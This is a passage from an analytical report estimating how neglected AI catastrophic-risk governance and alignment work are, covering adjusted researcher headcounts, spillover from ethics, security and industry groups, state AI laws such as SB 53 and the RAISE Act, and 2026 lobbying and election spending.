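| Additionality | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.0) | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) |
| 1 − capabilities offset | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.0) | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.0) |
| Skill | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) |
| **Adjusted headcount** | **259** | **32** |

The adjusted headcount is 291. The 400 other researchers make up 40% of the people but only 11% of that headcount. So even if conference papers show that the field is much larger than McAleese found, the effort directed at catastrophic failure may be only slightly larger.

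| What changes | Total with low values | Total with high values |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 138 | 469 |
| Additionality | 207 | 375 |
| Capabilities offset | 222 | 328 |
| Skill | 204 | 379 |
| All four | 54 | 910 |

Relevance affects the total most. Changing it alone moves the total by a factor of 3.4, while each of the other factors moves it by less than a factor of two. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, combining them as proportional changes gives a range of about 114 to 537. Including commercially motivated work would mean leaving out the additionality factor, which raises the central total from 291 to 388.

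Comparing 291 for technical work with McAleese's unadjusted 500 for governance would again count one field more strictly than the other, because governance research that no government could use should be discounted too. With the central weights for technical work, governance has the smaller adjusted headcount if its own discount factors multiply to less than 0.58. That threshold falls to 0.11 with all the low weights, and with all the high weights governance has fewer people even without a discount.

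## Does other AI policy work make catastrophic-risk governance less neglected?

Most people who work on AI policy are mainly trying to do something other than prevent catastrophe. A narrow count of people working on catastrophic-risk governance leaves out civil-rights lawyers, company lobbyists and defence analysts, but some of the laws they fight over affect how likely a catastrophe is. Governance is less neglected than that count suggests if enough of their work reduces the risk, but the specialists are less likely to succeed if enough of it gets in their way.

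### Adding up the spillovers

Spillover is the part of one group's effort that helps or hinders an aim the group does not itself pursue. One way to include it is to give each group a weight between −1 and 1:

effective effort = dedicated people + the sum, over all other groups, of (people × spillover weight)

A weight of 1 means that each member of a group does as much for catastrophic-risk governance as a specialist. At 0 they make no difference, and at −1 each member cancels out one specialist's work. The group sizes and weights in this example are invented.

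| Group | People | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk specialists | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Ethics and civil rights | 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 |
| National security | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Industry policy teams | 3,000 | −0.05 | −150 |
| **Effective effort** | | | **350** |

The other 6,000 people add the equivalent of only 50 specialists. But they outnumber specialists 20 to 1, so raising or lowering all three of their weights by 0.05 would change the total by the equivalent of 300 specialists, the size of the dedicated field.

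| What changes | Effective effort |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 350 |
| Ethics groups help more (0.2) | 650 |
| Ethics groups compete for attention (−0.05) | 150 |
| National-security work helps more (0.3) | 550 |
| National-security work feeds an arms race (−0.1) | 150 |
| Industry is neutral (0) | 500 |
| Industry opposes more effectively (−0.2) | −100 |

Even the ranking of the two fields by size can depend on a difference in weights too small to measure. The earlier narrow recount found 395 alignment researchers. Governance is smaller at 350, but raising the ethics weight from 0.05 to 0.08 would bring it to 410. Alignment also gets help from outside the field, so counting such help only for governance would bias the comparison. If each of the 100,000 machine-learning researchers in Aschenbrenner's estimate did a thousandth as much for alignment as a specialist, they would add the equivalent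 of 100 specialists.

The negative total in the last row shows that subtracting opponents is a poor way to estimate neglectedness. Under logarithmic returns, subtracting industry's 150 from 500 would make one more specialist look 43% more valuable (500/350), and that value would rise without limit as the total approached zero. But in the logarithmic race model, the number of opponents doesn't affect the value of another specialist. So 350 is a rough guide to how governance is faring, while 500 is the better figure for R.

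Even 500 may be too high, because the formula treats every helpful group as a substitute for specialists, while some are complements that make specialists' work more valuable. Allan Dafoe, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, gives examples of both relationships between governance and technical safety. Governance that eased competition between developers would partly substitute for safety research by reducing the burden on it. Technical methods for verifying what other countries are doing would complement governance, because they would make agreements easier to reach.

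Other policy work can also make work on catastrophic risk more valuable. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing, and support from unions and parents' groups raises it to 40%. An expert who improves the bill's section on catastrophic risk now does twice as much good in expectation. Including those groups in a headcount would be misleading, because it would make adding another specialist seem less valuable when their support has made it more valuable.

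### Ethics and civil-rights groups

Ethics and civil-rights groups work on problems such as discrimination, surveillance, privacy and harm to children. Many of them also backed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a bill about catastrophic risk that became law in September 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state.

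Three organisations sponsored SB 53. Two of them, Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, campaign for AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, also wanted wider access to computing power, and the bill set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. The group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) lists wider access before safety when describing what the law would achieve.

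The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries. Judging by their names and known work, about 14 are organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from AI, and at least 20 are unions or groups that campaign on children, privacy or consumer rights. The list shows that these groups can work together, but not that the unions and other campaigners contribute much to catastrophic-risk governance, since a letter of support may take one person a few hours. The state Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, so the extra supporters probably changed few votes there. They may have mattered more to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill on the same subject the year before.

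The European Union's AI Act gave catastrophic-risk specialists more to build on. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was mainly about product safety and fundamental rights, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute and other groups worried about catastrophe had wanted. The French, German and Italian governments argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European AI companies. Under the final Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. These duties bear on catastrophic risk, and specialists could get them added to a law that officials and civil-rights groups had already spent years on, so the earlier work complemented theirs.

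Ethics work might also reduce catastrophic risk without any such law. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to society now can make other existential risks worse. Dafoe thinks such indirect causes can matter as much as direct ones, just as policies against smoking can do more about cancer than chemotherapy. They matter most if the danger is structural, arising from many people's reasonable decisions rather than one person's malice or carelessness. An analyst who expects catastrophe to come through weakened democracies and failing institutions should therefore give ethics work more weight than one who expects a single superintelligent system to escape its developer. The 2022 paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate the size of their effects, so it supports a positive weight but not a specific figure.

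### Industry policy teams

Trade associations were the main opponents of SB 53. Five business groups opposed it outright, and four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators changed it. To meet these objections, legislators dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

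But Anthropic supported the bill, saying that it and other leading developers already followed most of the practices the bill required, and that without a law, competition might push them to do less. An average weight doesn't show this kind of division. An average of −0.05 could come from 3,000 people who each hinder a little, or from 300 who help at a weight of 0.4 and 2,700 who hinder at −0.1.

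Addressing some of the opponents' objections would also have made the bill broader. The Chamber of Commerce and two allied associations objected that a revenue threshold would miss small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A specialist in catastrophic risk could easily agree with that, though the associations also asked for looser rules in the same letter.

Industry pressure removed more from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored to address severe risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons and automated crime. Technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Governor Hochul then proposed replacing almost all of its text with California's,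 according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

The compromise kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and created an office to enforce the law. It dropped a ban on releasing unsafe models and a computing-cost threshold that would have covered developers in China and well-funded companies with little revenue. The maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million in the version legislators passed to $3 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to competing pressure from industry and from sponsors who wanted stronger rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

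If industry's work is weighted at −0.05, it cancels half the work of the 300 specialists in the example. That seems about right for New York, where the law lost its only outright prohibition but kept its requirements for reporting and safety plans. The weight might understate opposition elsewhere, because a bill that never reaches a vote leaves no list of amendments that would show industry's influence.

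### National-security work

National-security officials and analysts want to protect their country from rivals and attackers. Their best-known AI policy is the US restriction on chip exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, mainly to slow China's military modernisation and weapons development. It did not design the rules to stop an AI system from escaping control.

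The controls still affect catastrophic risk, but it is hard to say whether they raise or lower it. They created officials and legal powers concerned with where advanced chips go, and any treaty limiting large training runs would probably need both. A longer American lead might also give American companies more time for safety work. But the controls might convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race, and Dafoe warns that developers who think the winner takes everything will cut corners on safety. Whether the weight is 0.1 or −0.1 depends largely on how the Chinese government responds.

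Other work by this group overlaps more clearly with catastrophic-risk governance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions an executive order of June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, focused on cybersecurity. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks is close to testing it for other dangerous abilities. Dafoe also points to nuclear stability, since better sensors and AI analysis of satellite images could make it easier to find and destroy another country's weapons. Few specialists in AI governance know enough about nuclear command to work on that.

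National-security experts may also be the only people able to address some risks from governments themselves, where their work would substitute for work that civilian specialists can't easily do. For example, California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a disaster caused by a lawful military use of AI.

### The fight over pre-emption

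The dispute over pre-emption is about whether federal rules should override state laws on AI. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican members of Congress had tried several times to make this happen. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws. A White House framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The aim was lighter regulation, and pre-emption could remove state laws on catastrophic risk along with those on discrimination.

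The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has contested each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency has the power to cancel state laws. If courts accept that argument in a privacy or discrimination case, it will also protect SB 53. EPIC is therefore doing much of the legal work that specialists in catastrophic risk would otherwise have to pay for.

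EPIC has also had setbacks on laws that matter more to its own members. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, drew lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies on notices to the public. Neither law had much to do with catastrophic risk, so defending the first did little directly for catastrophic-risk governance.

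In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years and make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed blocking state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats among the other critics.

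A different bill might split that alliance. The FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier laws. It would exempt generally applicable law, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors, which are what most of the child-safety and civil-rights groups care about. If the exemptions satisfied those groups, specialists would have fewer allies in defending the frontier laws, and the ethics weight would fall even if no one's views changed.

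In November 2026 Trahan proposed instead that federal law set minimum requirements, so that stronger state laws would stay in force. This would remove most of the conflict, although Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is stronger.

### How separate the researchers are

Spillover is probably smaller when the groups rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

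The two fields are less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests. More than half of the authors with at least two papers, 2,328 of 4,564, had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2% within theirs. These two percentages produce exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice hides the people most likely to carry ideas between the fields.

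Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. A few prolific authors hold most research networks together, so this result is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of pairs of authors, one from each field, are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

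In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to identify safety and ethics papers among 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers (34) in 2020 to 6.4% (1,282) in 2025, and overtook ethics, which had 6.0% (1,213). The conference-paper survey described earlier found a similar rise, but covered only three of these ten conferences.

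The fields also rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, while 1% include data from human participants and 0.4% use audits. About 10% of ethics papers include participant data and 5% use audits. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

The counts allow a rough guess at the ethics weight, at least for research. Silva and Oduro classed 140 ethics papers under regulation and standards, 111 under audit methods and access, and 93 under documentation and transparency. These subjects are close to what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and they make up 8% of ethics papers. If half the value of each of these papers carried over to catastrophic-risk governance, and the rest of the field contributed nothing, the average weight would be 0.04. Safety researchers had published only 34 papers on policy or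 auditing, about a tenth as many as in those three ethics categories. Even a small weight could add substantially to governance research, but the counts don't show whether the people who draft laws on catastrophic risk read these papers.

### The complaint from the other side

Many people in AI ethics think concern about catastrophic risk has drawn attention away from the harms AI does now. Silva and Oduro argue that money and political influence have made safety the main way of judging AI, and that the field treats racism as a lesser problem because of whom it harms rather than how severely. They found that most companies' safety frameworks respond to dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not to racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as the exceptions. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro say this is partly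 because they classed most studies of social bias in language models as ethics. But of 254 papers focused on race, regardless of field, only three described the harm in safety terms.

Paper counts provide less support for the claim that ethics research has lost out. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213, while the number of accepted papers of all kinds roughly tripled. Ethics research also moved further into mainstream conferences, as the share of its papers at specialist ethics venues fell from 40% to 32%. The counts don't show whether it would have grown faster without competition from safety research.

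Research on catastrophe also made up a small share of the safety papers. Only 28 were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Adding scalable oversight, monitoring, agent foundations and model organisms brings the total to 199, or 9% of safety papers. So ethics researchers can be right that "safety" now dominates even if few people work on catastrophic risk, as specialists in it say.

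The complaint is also about public attention. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether such talk makes people care less about present harms. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they instead rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

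As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate risks. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a low value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
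|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study supports the idea of distraction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's result implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall is probably small. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

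The experiments tested one brief exposure to headlines among people who take online surveys. Years of news coverage could have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If safety and ethics groups compete for the same funders or the same limited time in a legislature, one group's work could leave the other with less, even though the public cares about both.

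## How does industry political spending compare with catastrophic-risk advocacy?

AI companies and their trade associations spend many times more on lobbying the American government than groups concerned with catastrophic risk do. In the 2026 elections, however, super PACs that favour AI regulation reported spending about $44 million, while those that favour lighter rules reported about $28 million. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) The effect of another dollar for catastrophic-risk governance depends both on these totals and on how money affects political contests.

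### Who lobbies on AI

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26% of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Their analysis for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was based on mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres in lobbying disclosures. About 90% of the lobbyists counted in 2025 had mentioned artificial intelligence itself.

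Because many lobbyists work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, 5,016 (82%) were with companies or their trade groups. The other 1,094 were with clients such as unions, universities and advocacy organisations.

These figures overstate the opposition to rules about catastrophic risk. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one quarterly form counts as much as one who worked on nothing else all year, and Tanglis and O'Grady say the lobbyists in their count handle many other issues. Most of the clients also have little at stake in such rules. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51 lobbyists working on AI, more than Amazon or Google. Netflix and the medical device maker Medtronic had 30 each, and Walmart had 28. A law like California's SB 53, which applies to the developers of the most powerful models, would place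 no requirements on these four companies.

The list of the 30 largest clients allows a rough correction. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google account for 211 pairings. The total rises to 577, about 12% of the corporate pairings, when we add the US Chamber of Commerce, three other trade associations, the investor Andreessen Horowitz, the data company Scale AI and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. If each pairing represented a tenth of a full-time job spent on catastrophic-risk rules, which is probably too high, those 577 would equal about 58 full-time lobbyists. On the same assumption, all 5,016 corporate pairings would equal about 500.

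The search also misses some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company trying to influence data centre policy might write only "energy infrastructure" on its form. Advertising and public relations don't appear on the forms. The 1,094 non-corporate pairings don't measure catastrophic-risk advocacy either, since they include a university asking for AI research grants.

### Lobbying money

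OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the government watchdog POGO. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). It had spent almost the same amount, $5.8 million, in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

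The totals cover every issue a company lobbies on. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists some of the subjects in the second-quarter filings.

| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Child safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement, AI in health care |
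| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |

Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million in the same quarter. POGO's growth rate implies a combined total of about $6.1 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in that quarter, or about $2.9 million for Nvidia once the other two are subtracted. Because Nvidia makes chips, it presumably spends much of its effort on export rules rather than on what AI developers must do to prevent accidents.

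Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers a wider group of 11 technology and AI companies and their main trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, or about $84 million a year at that rate. That is large compared with any safety group's budget, but only 1.6% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* reports for all federal lobbying in 2025.

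These tallies leave out catastrophic-risk groups, whose spending has to be estimated from scattered filings. The AI Policy Network, which wants federal testing of advanced AI, reported spending $124,000 on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of what appears to be 2025, and $349,000 for the year to that point, according to Legis1, a site that summarises such filings. For the second quarter of 2026, Legis1 (2026) lists two reports of $110,000 each from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to Coefficient Giving. Neither report names an issue, so some or all of that money may have gone to other causes. Other filers include the American Security Fund, which the U.S. Senate lobbying database describes as a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity, and The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), which filed a report in January.

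If five to ten such groups each spent as much per quarter as the AI Policy Network did, and all of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's lobbying concerned AI, catastrophic-risk groups would spend $0.8 million to $1.5 million a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta spent $13.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 9 to 16 times as much. For Issue One's wider group, the multiple would be about 14 to 25.

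Even the highest of these ratios is far below the 300 to 1 in the 2026 forum post on advocacy. The industry total used in that ratio is close to what the largest industry super PAC network started with. Election money and lobbying money pay for different things, so they should be compared separately.

### Election money

Two networks did most of the AI election spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one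 for Republicans.

The industry's advantage depends on whether one counts money raised or money spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), published by Axios in October, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the election. The first figure is almost four times the second, but it includes Anthropic's gifts, and much of the rest was not spent on races for Congress.

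Super PAC filings give a closer comparison. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) adds up the independent expenditures (spending for or against named candidates) that AI-focused super PACs had reported by 6 November. The industry side had spent $27.9 million and the side favouring regulation $44.4 million. These figures come from Transformer's tracker, which collects new election filings every six hours (*About This Tracker*). Another tracker gives a combined total of $79 million rather than $72.3 million, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

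Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Its reported spending on candidates accounts for only part of the difference. Some of the starting sum may have been pledges. Curi reports that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, adds that the network passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it harder to see what the money bought.

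Most of the money Meta gave to political committees has gone unspent. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two Meta-funded committees, with $45 million and $20 million, as dormant. Unspent money can still influence legislators who fear that someone will use it against them. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, decided to give to candidates open to AI regulation after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and candidate advocacy. He told Curi of a concern that politicians would keep quiet for fear of a rich opponent. Counting only expenditures therefore somewhat understates the industry's influence.

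The side favouring regulation is also broader than catastrophic-risk advocacy. Gage separates groups worried about catastrophe from "AI Populists", whose main concern is who controls the technology. One populist group, the Guardrails Alliance, draws on tech workers and teachers' unions and had raised $11.7 million by October. Subtracting that from Curi's $48 million would leave about $36 million, some of which came from individual donors whose main concern may not be catastrophe either.

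### Where Anthropic fits

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network. Campaign Legal Center counts the company as part of the industry and Gage counts its money on the safety side, but neither classification is quite right.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's terms forbid the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* reports that the first $20 million could pay only for education and public awareness. Adding the $40 million to Curi's $48 million would therefore exaggerate what the safety side spent on candidates. But money that covers an organisation's public education work can free other donors' money for campaigns, so leaving the gift out would understate Anthropic's influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally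 gave $1 million to the super PAC network, and the company's terms did not restrict that donation.

Anthropic's lobbying is just as mixed. It lobbies for AI safety standards and supported SB 53, but it also lobbies on defence contracts. Both Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbies for data centres. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took some of its models offline, so part of its lobbying that quarter concerned its own products. An established developer may also gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not.

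Whether Anthropic's lobbying counts as industry or safety spending matters because catastrophic-risk groups spend so little. If those groups spend $1 million a quarter and Anthropic spent $2 million in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as in the second, then Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta together outspend the groups 13 to 1. Counting all of Anthropic's spending on the safety side reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1.

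Sorting individual donors by employer creates a similar problem. Transformer's tracker groups contributions by company, but some OpenAI and Anthropic staff gave to groups that supported Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. A researcher's donation to a candidate who wants to regulate OpenAI is not really political spending by OpenAI.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and most of the AI industry's money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Gage's results for the three kinds of AI spending are as follows.

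| Groups | Result in the general election |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three of its competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race: $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape important races.

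Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten people whom Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans, so the table does not show that pro-regulation money was more effective. Public First spent on both parties in the same year, and its results followed party lines, which suggests that the national swing had much more effect than its spending did.

Sources also disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The poll result and Hashim's view are compatible if many of those voters would have chosen the same party anyway.

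The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District avoids the problem of the national swing. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was a smaller setback for supporters of regulation than their spending suggests. Bores said afterwards that the money had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

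Most of the industry's advertising tried to avoid the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Candidates who win this way may feel obliged to their donors, but voters haven't endorsed any position on AI by electing them.

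Win rates are a poor measure of this spending because donors can back candidates who are likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes this pattern at Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks resemble. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups also chose safe races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

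The results may still affect catastrophic-risk legislation. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill on frontier AI in early 2027, partly because the industry's losses make its super PACs less frightening. The forecast could be wrong, since President Trump would have to sign the bill. If it is right, Leading the Future's money served mainly as a threat, which its public losses made less believable.

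### A model of opposed spending

Being outspent is often given as a reason to donate. The contest model used earlier for headcounts, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, shows when it is one. With S for what one side spends and O for what its opponents spend:

chance of winning = S/(S + O)

The gain from another dollar is the slope of this chance with respect to S:

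marginal value of S = O/(S + O)²

An extra dollar adds less as S grows. If opponents spend $30 million, another million adds about 3.1 percentage points when the side has $1 million but 0.8 points when it has $30 million. The effect of O is less obvious. For a side with $10 million, the model gives these results.

| Opponents spend | Chance of winning | Gain per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | 0.8 points |
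| $10 million | 50% | 2.5 points |
| $30 million | 25% | 1.9 points |
| $100 million | 9% | 0.8 points |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.1 points |

With S fixed, another dollar is worth most when the two sides spend the same. As with headcounts, being heavily outspent does not by itself make a dollar more valuable. An extra dollar is worth no more to a side outspent ten to one than to the side outspending it, because the first will probably lose and the second will probably win with or without the dollar.

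The slope can also be written in a form closer to the usual definition of neglectedness. If P is the chance of winning, then

marginal value of S = P(1 − P)/S

Here 1/S represents neglectedness and P(1 − P) represents tractability. P(1 − P) is 0.25 in an even contest, 0.08 for a side outspent ten to one, and 0.01 for a side outspent a hundred to one. A small advocacy budget raises 1/S, but a powerful opponent can lower P(1 − P) by a larger factor.

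Within a single contest, the side that spends less gains more from an extra dollar than its opponent does, in proportion to O/S. In the 2026 elections, the industry spent less, at $27.9 million against $44.4 million for supporters of regulation. If all that money had been spent in one contest, the formula implies that an extra million dollars would have gained the industry 0.85 points and supporters of regulation 0.53.

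Lobbying looks more promising than elections for a donor worried about catastrophe. Suppose catastrophic-risk groups spend $4 million a year on lobbying, and the companies and associations in Issue One's count spend $84 million, all of it opposing them. The groups would have a 4.5% chance of winning, and another million would add 1.1 percentage points, twice as much as in the elections. But most of the $84 million concerns other subjects. If a quarter of it opposed catastrophic-risk rules, the groups' chance of winning would be 16%, and another million would add 3.4 points. A careless reading of Public Citizen's count would therefore exaggerate the opposition and make lobbying for safety rules look less worthwhile than it is.

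The comparison holds only if electing a sympathetic member of Congress is as valuable as getting a clause into a bill. That is doubtful, because the two achieve different things and the first may be necessary for the second.

### How much does money matter?

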